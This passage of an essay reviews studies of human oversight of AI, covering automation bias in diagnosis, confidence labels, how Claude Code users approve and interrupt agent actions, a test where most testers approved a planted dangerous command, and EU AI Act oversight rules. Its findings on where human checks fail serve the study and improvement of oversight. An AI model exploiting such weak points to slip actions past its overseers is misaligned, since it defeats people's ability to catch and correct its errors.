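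The researchers asked people in this experiment not to consult outside sources, so someone who took the reminder to verify seriously could check an answer only by rereading the question and thinking again. The disclaimer might help more where people can look things up, though it might help less if they see it every day and stop reading it.

The disclaimer raised d′ by 0.44 and the French workshop raised it by 0.25, but these gains aren't directly comparable because the tasks, the advice and the participants' ages were all different. To find out whether a disclaimer works better than a lesson, researchers would have to randomise both in one experiment. The 2026 Lahore trial of prompts to check AI advice can't provide that comparison either. All 72 of its physicians had been trained, so it can only test what prompts add to training.

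### Knowing enough to check

The travel agent can check a passport rule by finding the right government page. Someone who asks a chatbot about a mole on her arm has an answer that is harder to check. She can read the explanation, but she may not know whether an irregular border matters more than the colour, or whether her mole's border is irregular.

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Xu and colleagues had nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, use an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. The tool explained its diagnoses in plain language. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study by Xu's department at Columbia University (DBMI), reports that these explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the tool was right and reduced it by about 21% when the tool was wrong.

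Laypeople therefore seem to have deferred more without getting better at judging the diagnoses. The explanations were persuasive whether or not the diagnosis was right, whereas explanations that helped people judge would have reduced the harm from wrong diagnoses. If the 13% and 21% are both percentage points, laypeople gain overall only if the AI is right more than about 62% of the time.

Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave them a wrong diagnosis with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did. Xu's explanation is that an expert can compare the AI's reasoning with what they already know, while a less experienced person may treat the reasoning itself as evidence. For example, a physician who reads that a lesion is harmless because it is symmetrical can look at the lesion and see that it is asymmetrical.

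Subject knowledge is different from AI literacy. A physician who knows nothing about how language models work may still recognise a bad diagnosis that an AI researcher might miss.

The physicians may have mostly ignored the AI, though. To show that expertise helps people tell the AI's correct diagnoses from its wrong ones, a study would also have to find that physicians benefit from the correct ones, at least in cases they would otherwise get wrong. Researchers also can't randomly assign medical experience, so other differences between physicians and laypeople, such as their confidence in disagreeing with a diagnosis, may contribute to the result.

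Even physicians deferred noticeably more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis, especially when the suggestion came with an explanation. Xu calls this a form of automation bias. A clinic could reduce it by having the software hide its suggestion until the physician has entered a diagnosis, which is one of the forcing functions from 2021.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer can reduce a physician's deference and also show her where to look for errors. Suppose she is right 70% of the time alone, the AI is right 90% of the time, each case has two possible diagnoses, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's.

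| | Share of cases | AI wrong in these cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She and the AI agree | 66% | 4.5% |
| She and the AI disagree | 34% | 21% |

If she reviews only the cases where she and the AI disagree, she checks about a third of the cases and has a chance to catch 70% of the AI's errors. Checking is then less work, and each disagreement gives her a specific reason for suspicion. If she sees the AI's diagnosis first and is swayed by it, many of those disagreements never appear.

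But she shouldn't keep her own diagnosis whenever they disagree, because the AI would still be right in 79% of those cases. The disagreement is useful if she can re-examine the patient, order a test or ask a colleague. If she can't do any of these, answering first may just make her more attached to an answer that is probably wrong.

### Overruling the AI

Even if the travel agent remembers that the correct figure is six months, he still has to trust his memory over a chatbot's confidently worded answer.

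Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how an AI's apparent confidence affects this decision. They had 184 adults answer 20 logic puzzles, see advice from a simulated AI, and answer again. The advice was right half the time, and a label gave the AI's confidence as high, moderate or low. On eight puzzles the label was a good guide, with high confidence for correct advice or low confidence for wrong advice. On seven it was misleading, with high confidence for wrong advice or low for correct advice. On the other five, confidence was moderate.

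People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after advice with accurate labels, but by only two points after advice with misleading labels. Fregosi and colleagues used an index that rises as people abandon more correct answers for wrong advice. It was 0.14 when the AI had low confidence in that advice and 0.46 when it had high confidence.

The labels also affected people whose first answers were wrong. They accepted correct advice more often than they rejected it when it was labeled high confidence, but mostly kept their wrong answers when it was labeled low confidence. People also rated high-confidence advice as more useful, averaging 2.5 out of 4, compared with 1.9 for low-confidence advice.

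Accurate labels improved discrimination in the sense that people accepted more correct advice and rejected more wrong advice. But a person could get the same benefit by following the labels without reading the puzzles, and would then make mistakes when the labels were wrong. The misleading labels had roughly that effect. The labels seem to have raised deference to some answers and lowered it to others without making people better at assessing the advice themselves. That may be good enough if the labels are reliable, but people who depend on them have no protection when the AI is confidently wrong.

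Every puzzle in the experiment had a confidence label, so the experiment doesn't show how much accurate labels help compared with none. The puzzles labelled moderate confidence allow a rough comparison, since that label gave little indication of whether the advice was right. Fregosi and colleagues' measure of appropriate reliance was 43% on those puzzles, 47% with accurate labels and 25% with misleading ones. Misleading labels may therefore have reduced appropriate reliance much more than accurate labels increased it. But everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so some of the difference could come from the puzzles themselves.

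The confidence an AI expresses may also change how sure people are of themselves. Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the AI's. The effect lasted after the AI was gone. Feedback on people's answers reduced it but didn't remove it.

People who misjudge advice may not sense their mistake. On Bo and colleagues' logic questions, participants' confidence rose more after they had followed bad advice or rejected good advice than after they had handled it correctly. The disclaimer also helped somewhat here, since among people who saw it and took the AI's advice, confidence rose less when the advice was wrong than when it was right.

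Overruling an AI is probably harder on a logic puzzle than on a passport rule. Someone solving a puzzle has only her own reasoning to set against the AI's, and if the AI is usually better at puzzles, she has good reason to hesitate. A travel agent checking a passport rule only has to open the government's page and know that it is a better source than the chatbot. He doesn't have to decide whether he is cleverer than the chatbot.

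## Oversight at work and in law

In most studies so far, people received one piece of advice at a time and accepted or rejected it. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that can use tools to take actions, can take many steps before anyone checks them. If a travel agency employee tells one to arrange a trip, it might compare fares, choose a hotel, pay the deposit and email the client. She is still responsible for the result, but she has to decide which steps to check and when to intervene.

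Her oversight behaviour is what she observably does to supervise the agent. It has five parts:

- Reviewing: she looks at a plan, an action or a finished result.
- Approving: she lets an action go ahead, either case by case or by giving permission in advance.
- Interrupting: she stops the agent while it is working.
- Correcting: she changes its instructions or fixes its work.
- Escalating: she passes the decision to someone with more knowledge or authority.

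Reviewing is the hardest of these behaviours to observe, because the software records the same approval whether or not the reviewer read what she approved. Counts of these behaviours don't measure her judgement, because stopping a correct payment also counts as an interruption.

### Approving more and interrupting more

The largest body of data on this behaviour comes from Anthropic, which sells the agent it studied. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, which reads files, writes code and runs commands on a programmer's computer. At the time, users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

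More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. Suppose Claude Code is about to edit the wrong file. A new user sees the permission request and refuses it. An experienced user lets the agent run, notices the edit and stops it. Both prevent the mistake, but only the experienced user interrupts a turn.

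Experienced users accept more of the AI's individual actions without looking at them first, but they may be just as demanding about the finished program. Whether they defer more therefore depends on which of these we count.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubled, but 91% of experienced users' turns still ran without an interruption. It is unknown how many of those turns should have been stopped.

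Users made many interruptions for reasons other than catching errors. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, users had enough help to continue by themselves. Experienced users might interrupt more partly because they realise sooner that they have what they need.

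The two increases may come from different people. Suppose 40% of experienced users' sessions run on automatic approval and those users interrupt 3% of turns, while the users who approve each action interrupt 13%. If all sessions have the same number of turns, the average is 9%, even though the people on automatic approval are hardly watching.

### Experience, selection and harder tasks

Harder tasks could produce the same increase in interruptions even if experience doesn't change how people supervise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that all users stop the agent in 60% of the turns in which it goes wrong and 2% of the others. If it goes wrong in 5% of turns on easy tasks, users will interrupt about 5% of turns. If experienced users set harder tasks and it goes wrong in 12% of turns, they will interrupt about 9%.

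Harder tasks could also explain the increase in automatic approval, because approving every step becomes tedious when there are hundreds. Anthropic found a similar pattern among companies that build software on its models, where some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Claude made these classifications and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

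How often people intervene also depends on how well the agent performs. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have intervened less because there were fewer mistakes to correct.

Self-selection is another possible explanation. The figures on automatic approval cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. A user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 in that time, and such heavy users probably differed from the average newcomer from the start. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always use automatic approval, and 50 of the 80 cautious ones later give up on the product. The rate of automatic approval among remaining users rises from 20% to 40%, even though nobody has changed their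 habits.

Anthropic acknowledges several of these problems, including harder tasks and the effect of the default settings. It also points out that software is unusually easy to supervise this way, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. A lawyer who lets an agent draft a contract has no such test and may discover a bad clause only when someone relies on it.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first session, assign them tasks at random and plant errors in the agent's work. They could then see whether people stopped a larger share of the errors as they gained experience, and whether they also stopped more of its correct work.

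### Expertise in the task

Experience with an agent is different from knowledge of the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rates each user's expertise in the task on five levels from novice to expert. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a program must enforce and catches the case it gets wrong.

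Experts handed over more work at a time. A typical instruction from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, and one from an expert led to about 12, or 140% more. Much of that gap reflects differences in what people were doing. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each step up in expertise was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more over the four steps from novice to expert.

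Experts also recovered more often when something went wrong. In sessions with clear signs of trouble, such as errors or failed tests, novices reached a verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

These results would fit people who give the agent more freedom and are also better at correcting it. But Claude rated users' expertise from the transcripts, looking at how precisely they gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, so people counted as experts partly because they supervised well. A separate test of subject knowledge before the session would avoid this problem.

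The study also found that people made, on average, about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Someone can be quite strict about the goal while leaving most of the commands unread.

### Clicking through permission requests

People seem to treat plans and single actions very differently. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action.

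Approving 97% of requests isn't necessarily a mistake, since most commands are harmless. To find out what happens with a harmful one, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each tester's coding session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. (Approving it had no consequences, because only the text on the screen had changed.)

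If the testers approved harmless requests as often as ordinary users approve all requests, their d′ was about 0.8 and their c about −1.5. These values are close to those of the Florida students who accepted nearly all of a chatbot's advice on Python.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. They were more likely to have stopped reading the commands than to have forgotten what a dangerous one looks like, though the testers who got through many requests may also have been hastier from the start.

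Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had a commercial reason to make manual approval look bad. The testers also worked in an environment made for the study, and might have been more careful with their own files. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

Since 14 August 2026, the automated check has been the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's plans for individuals and teams. This makes the February data harder to repeat, because new users now start with little manual approval, which many experienced users used to choose for themselves. Any comparison of new and experienced users will now have to allow for the different defaults they started with.

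### Physicians and a meaningless label

Overseers can fail even when they make every decision themselves and see each result. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments with 223 physicians (105 in the first and 118 in the second). They gave the physicians an AI system whose output was useless, along with the evidence needed to discover this.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physician rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100.

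The patients' labels had no bearing on the drug's effect. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero.

| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment: patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
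| First experiment: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second experiment: patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Second experiment: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Following the labels made the evidence misleading. In the first experiment, physicians gave the drug to more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, so more of those patients recovered. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of them would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. A physician who only noticed which group did better would have concluded that the AI was right, but her own treatment decisions caused the difference. She had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other to discover the error.

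This can't explain the second experiment, in which 70% of patients in both groups recovered whether or not they were treated. There the physicians had to notice that untreated patients did just as well. In the group labelled highly sensitive, the average physician left only six or seven of the 30 patients untreated, so she had few to compare with the treated ones. But she left about 19 patients in the other group untreated, about 13 of whom recovered, and still rated the drug at around 47.

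Only the physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability, and they did so once, after the last patient. Their average rating was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Without an earlier rating, we can't tell whether the evidence had reduced their trust. Physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels detectably more closely when deciding whom to treat, so here too trust was a poor guide to deference.

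The experiments don't show that AI was the problem, because they had no group without labels and no group that believed a human had assigned the labels. Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern among anonymous internet users in an earlier version of the task that didn't attribute the classification to an AI, so any official-looking label might have had this effect.

Vinas and colleagues also didn't measure AI literacy, so we can't tell whether more AI-literate physicians did better. They didn't tell the physicians whether the system had been tested, and they think most probably assumed it had. That is a sensible assumption in a hospital, where physicians are trained to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues suggest that physicians with research training might be readier to challenge a classification, but nobody has tested this.

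### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act deals with staff knowledge and human oversight in separate articles. Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them in their work. It has applied since February 2025, but was weakened by the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026.

Article 4 originally required organisations to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to help staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf develop AI literacy. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that organisations need not guarantee a particular level for any individual. An agency that offers its travel staff a decent course could therefore comply even if some of them learn little from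 it.

The introduction to the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), says the strict duty was changed because organisations had said it didn't suit all of them and because it created extra work, especially for smaller companies. It adds that the European Commission and national governments should help with training and materials, and could draw on DigComp and the AI literacy framework for schools.

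Article 14 covers human oversight, but only of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A coding assistant isn't normally one of them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

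- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which appears in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, still includes the duty to assign competent people.

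The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus moved the start date for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as many medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, a company that ranks job applicants with AI has to support its recruiters' AI literacy, but the Act doesn't require it to give them the authority to overrule the ranking.

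### Does awareness make oversight effective?

There is little evidence that knowing about automation bias helps people resist it, though that possibility is why Article 14 mentions awareness of the bias. The Paderborn participants who read a reminder to stay sceptical switched to the AI's advice as often as those who did not. The testers who approved dangerous commands did so even though they presumably knew that commands can be dangerous.

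A low opinion of AI advice may not stop people from being misled by it. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it had the AI label, but inaccurate advice made physicians' diagnoses worse under either label.

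Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation, concludes from the Lahore trial of flawed advice that the solution is better system design rather than better education. But every physician in that trial was trained, and the trial didn't compare system designs.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that awareness of automation bias is only one item in a list that also covers understanding the system, overruling it and stopping it. Deployers also have to give the people overseeing the system authority and support. For systems that identify people from a distance by their biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This check could catch some errors even if neither person knows what automation bias is.

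This is a good answer to the claim that the law only requires training. But people in the experiments also failed when they had some of the other things on the list. The power to intervene doesn't help someone who sees no reason to use it. The physicians with the meaningless labels had full authority over each treatment, and the testers could have refused the dangerous command with one click.

Design could give people a reason to question the AI. The physicians' software could have shown recovery rates for treated and untreated patients under each label, and the pattern would have been fairly easy to see after 60 patients. The testers might have refused more dangerous commands if they had seen only the five riskiest requests instead of 50 routine ones. These remedies are plausible, but neither study tested them.

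Some designs make oversight depend on the AI itself. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. These questions are useful when the agent is unsure, because they direct the person's attention to a specific problem. But if the agent is confidently wrong, it won't ask, and a person who has come to rely on its questions may not check its work.

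Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anything safer. The company would benefit from lighter rules, but its own data on permission requests support the argument. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, not that they approve every action. However, it doesn't specify what share of errors overseers have to catch, so a company could formally comply by providing a stop button that nobody uses.

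An employer can test whether oversight works. Suppose a recruiter checks an AI's decisions on 200 job applications in each eight-hour day. However well she understands automation bias, she has less than two and a half minutes for each application. Over a month, her employer mixes in 80 made-up applications, and the AI's decision is wrong on half of them. She overrules 10 of the 40 wrong decisions and 8 of the 40 right ones, so she is barely telling them apart. The employer then halves her workload and repeats the test with new applications. If she now overrules 24 of the wrong decisions and still only 8 of the right ones, the extra time has probably improved her judgement. If she overrules 24 of each, she has only become warier, and more good applicants will be delayed because she overrules correct decisions.

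## When deferring is compatible with autonomy

A course that improves people's judgement may have succeeded even if they accept as much AI advice as before, because they may already have been accepting about the right amount. Following a source can be a competent choice for someone who has good reason to think it reliable, as when a patient takes a pharmacist's word on which medicines not to combine.

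It is harder to say whether she is also autonomous. Autonomy here means self-government, as in philosophy, not the psychological need to act by one's own choice.

### When accepting everything scores higher

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a user accepts 95% of its correct answers and rejects 40% of its wrong ones. Her score for appropriate reliance is:

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 89.5%

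Someone who accepts every answer without reading it scores 90%.

The user can tell correct answers from wrong ones reasonably well. Her d′ is about 1.4, slightly better than user B's in the earlier example. But because 900 of every 1,000 answers are correct, she rejects more correct answers (45) than wrong ones (40). With the same discrimination, she could score at most about 91%, and to do so she would have to defer more, accepting about 99% of the correct answers and 81% of the wrong ones. Her present approach beats accepting everything only if the AI is right less than about 89% of the time.

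The score treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose a travel agent accepts answers about passports at these rates, each wrong answer she accepts costs the agency €500, and she looks up the rule for €4 whenever she rejects one. Her approach would cost €30,340 per 1,000 answers, compared with €50,000 if she accepted everything. Rejecting a correct answer can also be the worse mistake. For example, ignoring a hospital AI's correct warning that a patient has sepsis may be much worse than responding to a false alarm.

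The score also leaves out accountability. A loan officer may have to explain why she refused an applicant, and telling him that the AI is usually right doesn't give him the reason.

A user who accepts everything for two years may also lose, through lack of practice, her ability to catch 40% of the AI's errors. The loss won't matter while the AI stays at 90% accuracy. But if its accuracy falls to 70%, she will score 70% instead of the 78.5% she would have scored with her old skill.

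### Letting a better source decide

In *Why Think for Yourself?*, Matheson (2022) describes a tension between thinking for oneself and caring about the truth, because the best available way to find an answer is typically to ask someone who knows more.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that a layperson has good reason to believe something if she has good reason to think an expert has good reasons for it, even if she couldn't understand them. He believed that relativity physics was correct, for example, although he had struggled with first-year calculus and might never be able to follow the evidence. He concluded that rationality "sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself", because someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. But he thought this rational deference undermines intellectual autonomy.

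Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, disagrees with that last step. On her account, I am justified in treating someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by trying to figure it out myself. Because that judgement is mine, believing on authority is "not only compatible with autonomy, but follows from it".

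Two travel agents might both accept every passport answer a chatbot gives. One has checked 50 of its answers against government websites and found 49 correct, while the other just likes its confident tone. Only the first has made anything like the judgement Zagzebski describes, but both would get the same score on a measure of deference.

Zagzebski also holds that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons, not be added to them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines how this view applies to AI systems that outperform their users. The main argument for replacement is based on track record. If a system is reliably more accurate than a user, mixing in her own reasons will tend to make her less accurate. For example, the user who scored 89.5% by exercising her judgement could have scored 90% without it.

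Lange nevertheless rejects the view. An AI can be more accurate overall and still lack something the user knows, and its record may lead her to assume that it has already taken her information into account. A doctor who sets aside her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis also has no reasoning left with which to question it. Lange would have users defer by default to an AI with a proven advantage, but withhold or reconsider their deference if:

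- the question falls outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable
- there is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same error
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees
- the user has her own reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

Lange describes the AI's answer as one reason among others. But when none of these exceptions applies, the user does exactly what she would do if the answer replaced her own reasons. The practical difference is that she has to watch for exceptions, and recognising them takes some knowledge of the subject.

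An exception improves a user's score only if the AI is more likely to be wrong than right in the cases the exception covers. The user in the example was right in 40 of her 85 rejections, or 47%. If she had rejected only 20 answers, each for a specific reason, and 15 of those answers had been wrong, she would have scored 91%.

Lange thinks that few current AI systems qualify for default deference. Narrow medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation come closest. A general chatbot is harder to assess, because answering questions about passport rules well is little evidence that it will be right about skin conditions.

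*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) raises the more basic objection that no AI system can have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions. This may defeat the claim that people are obliged to rely on accurate systems, but it doesn't make relying on them irrational, since people reasonably rely on thermometers without regarding them as experts.

Deferring to an AI can differ from deferring to a human expert. Hardwig says that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. When an AI states a passport rule, the chain can end with a government official. When an AI finds a pattern in X-rays that no radiologist can explain, nobody has that kind of evidence. Users have only the AI's track record, so they need to know how it was tested and on which patients.

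### Competence and authenticity

A good track record may not be enough if using the AI changes the user. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that autonomy in skilled decisions consists of competence, the ability to make informed judgements in the field, and authenticity, which means that the values behind those judgements are the person's own. They think AI support can weaken both.

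AI can weaken competence straight away because it gives few signs of failure. A radiologist running an MRI scan can see that a patient didn't hold his breath and that the images will be inaccurate. An AI that misreads the images usually gives no comparable sign, so its user has only a general claim about its reliability to go on. Buijsman and colleagues argue that people then can't tell when to start questioning the system.

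Competence can also fade over time. Buijsman and colleagues cite financial professionals who reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to work without it. In an experiment they also discuss, students who had reviewed each other's work with AI prompts gave shorter and more generic feedback once the prompts were gone. As they acknowledge, the experiment didn't follow students over the long term, so the students may never have acquired the skill rather than lost it.

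Buijsman and colleagues' main evidence about authenticity is an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant biased towards one side. Their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards tended to reflect that bias. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% noticed when it contradicted their view. Buijsman and colleagues argue that a change in values can be authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise they can't judge whether it fits who they are.

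The experiment doesn't quite show that anyone's views became inauthentic. The percentages measure whether people noticed the assistant's bias, not whether they noticed their own opinions changing. Someone could miss the bias, know that she had changed her mind, and be glad she did. Buijsman and colleagues also cite research in which people who had used a biased AI to classify medical images kept making its errors after they stopped using it. That is worrying, but misclassifying an image is more a failure of competence than a change in values.

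Buijsman and colleagues also think some losses of autonomy don't matter. A programmer who becomes worse at writing code alone may not have a problem if she writes better code with AI than she ever did without it. Calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic, and this rarely matters. But calculators are far more reliable than AI systems, and their serious failures are easier to spot, so Buijsman and colleagues would still have people who do high-risk work with AI practise doing it without AI.

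### Who should do the checking?

Digital literacy is an obvious remedy for lost competence. In reply to *Autonomy by Design*, the philosopher Sass proposed a version in which AI systems show how uncertain they are and explain their outputs, and professionals learn to use this information to decide which outputs need critical reflection.

In *The Role of Digital Literacy in Maintaining Autonomy in AI Decision-Support*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) support more AI literacy but think Sass puts too much of the burden on users and too little on designers. Their example is a driver supervising a self-driving car. She may know that the car can make mistakes and that she must intervene when it does. But mistakes are rare, so her attention drifts and she reacts more slowly. Warnings help only if she can still act on them. Buijsman and colleagues worry that the same will happen to people who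 do little except wait for an uncertain case, or whose workplace rewards quick decisions. They admit that this is an open question, and that training and enough time to reflect might prevent it.

One of their suggestions is to let the AI decide the cases where its uncertainty is low and have people review only the rest. Suppose the AI in the first example marks 200 of its 1,000 answers as uncertain, including 70 of its 100 errors. The same user reviews only these 200 instead of all 1,000, with the same acceptance rates as before. She now rejects 28 wrong answers and six or seven correct ones, and the overall score rises from 89.5% to about 92%. The score rises even though her judgement hasn't improved, because she now rejects more wrong answers than correct ones.

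The filter lets 30 errors through without anyone seeing them. It also depends on the AI's uncertainty being a good guide to its errors, which Buijsman and colleagues call an ongoing challenge.

*Autonomy by Design* describes a more radical division of labour, from breast cancer screening in Sweden. Normally two radiologists read each scan. In the trial, one radiologist and an AI read it independently, and either could flag it for further assessment. This detected more cancers with less work. The radiologist never saw the AI's opinion while reading the scan, so she couldn't defer to it and kept practising her own skill.

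It seems unfair to blame a user for missing an error she had no way to notice. She can't tell from a fluent answer that the AI's training data contained few cases like hers, but its designers could have the system warn her. Designers can't take on all the responsibility for catching errors, though. Buijsman and colleagues discuss NarxCare, a system that uses patients' medication purchases to predict opioid addiction. It doesn't account for the fact that some of these purchases may be painkillers for a pet, which a doctor can find out by asking the patient.

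The institution then has to let her act on what she learns. According to Buijsman and colleagues, doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises are labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licences. A sensible division of responsibility would have designers provide warnings, doctors contribute what they know about the patient, and hospitals and regulators ensure that a well-founded disagreement with the tool doesn't end a doctor's career.

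### Understanding, competence and voluntariness

A different account of autonomy, common in medical ethics, fits the doctor's problem better. In *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, Hofmann (2026) takes autonomy to require understanding, decision-making competence and voluntariness, and collects examples of how AI can support or undermine each. An AI can explain a treatment clearly or invent facts about it. It can help a doctor decide, or leave her out of practice, as has happened to endoscopists who used AI in colonoscopies. It can show people more options, or steer them toward one by listing it first. Hofmann didn't search the literature systematically, so his examples don't show how common these effects are.

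Both accounts include competence. Voluntariness and authenticity are different, though a person can lack both. A doctor who follows NarxCare to protect her licence still has her own values but isn't acting freely on them. Someone who has absorbed an assistant's opinions without noticing may be acting freely, but on values that aren't really hers.

Interpretive skill contributes something to each condition.

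| Condition | What interpretive skill can supply | What it can't supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | A sense of whether an answer is likely to be right | Facts that the provider doesn't disclose, such as how it tested the AI |
| Competence | Good decisions about which answers to accept | Time to think, and continued practice without AI |
| Voluntariness | Recognition of some attempts to steer the user | A real option to refuse |
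| Authenticity | Recognition of some one-sided advice | Awareness that her own values have changed |

How much digital skill contributes to understanding depends on what a person has to understand. If autonomy requires knowing why the AI gave its answer, hardly anyone using a modern system is autonomous. That standard seems too strict, because by Hardwig's argument most beliefs based on human expertise would fail it too. A more reasonable standard is that she understand the decision: what is at stake, what the alternatives are, and how far she can rely on the source. Digital skill helps her judge the source, but understanding the stakes and alternatives takes knowledge of the subject and of her own situation.

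Digital competence helps least with voluntariness. Hofmann gives the example of a town whose residents can get public benefits only through an AI scheduling system and have to accept its conditions. A resident who can see exactly what is wrong with the system's decision still has to accept it or go without the benefits.

### Could skill be enough?

There is a good case that people can defer to AI and stay autonomous as long as they have the skill to judge it. In *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026) treat autonomy in forming beliefs as a matter of degree, and count trusting others with good reason as part of it. They compare Agnes using Grammarly, a writing assistant, at age nine and as a professional editor. Both might accept 95% of the suggestions, but the child has minimal autonomy and the editor has a great deal, because the editor can tell which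 suggestions would spoil a sentence.

A defender of this view can answer the other worries too. The doctor under pressure from NarxCare still judges for herself but isn't free to act on her judgement, and an insurer or a strict boss could take away that freedom without any AI. People also absorb opinions from newspapers and colleagues without noticing, yet few people would conclude that reading a newspaper is incompatible with autonomy. If Agnes can judge the suggestions and is free to ignore them, it is hard to see what she gives up by accepting most of them.

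This argument is convincing for a single decision or a month of them, but less so over several years, because the skill that makes the editor's deference competent may fade while she defers. She may not notice the loss. Bracker and van Woudenberg describe this as "autonomy self-deception", in which someone keeps up an illusion of competence while becoming dependent, and people do tend to overrate work they have done with AI. The argument also works better for grammar than for values, because an editor can test whether she still spots a dangling participle but has no similar test for whether her taste in prose is still her own.

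Agnes could test part of this by editing one chapter a month with Grammarly switched off and asking a colleague to count the errors she misses. If the count stays low, she is still choosing to defer, but if it rises, she is coming to need the software. She may accept 95% of its suggestions in either case.

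## AI use, competence and well-being

Digital competence might matter for well-being even if it doesn't change how much people depend on AI. Two students could feel the same need for a chatbot, but the one who understands it better might suffer less from needing it.

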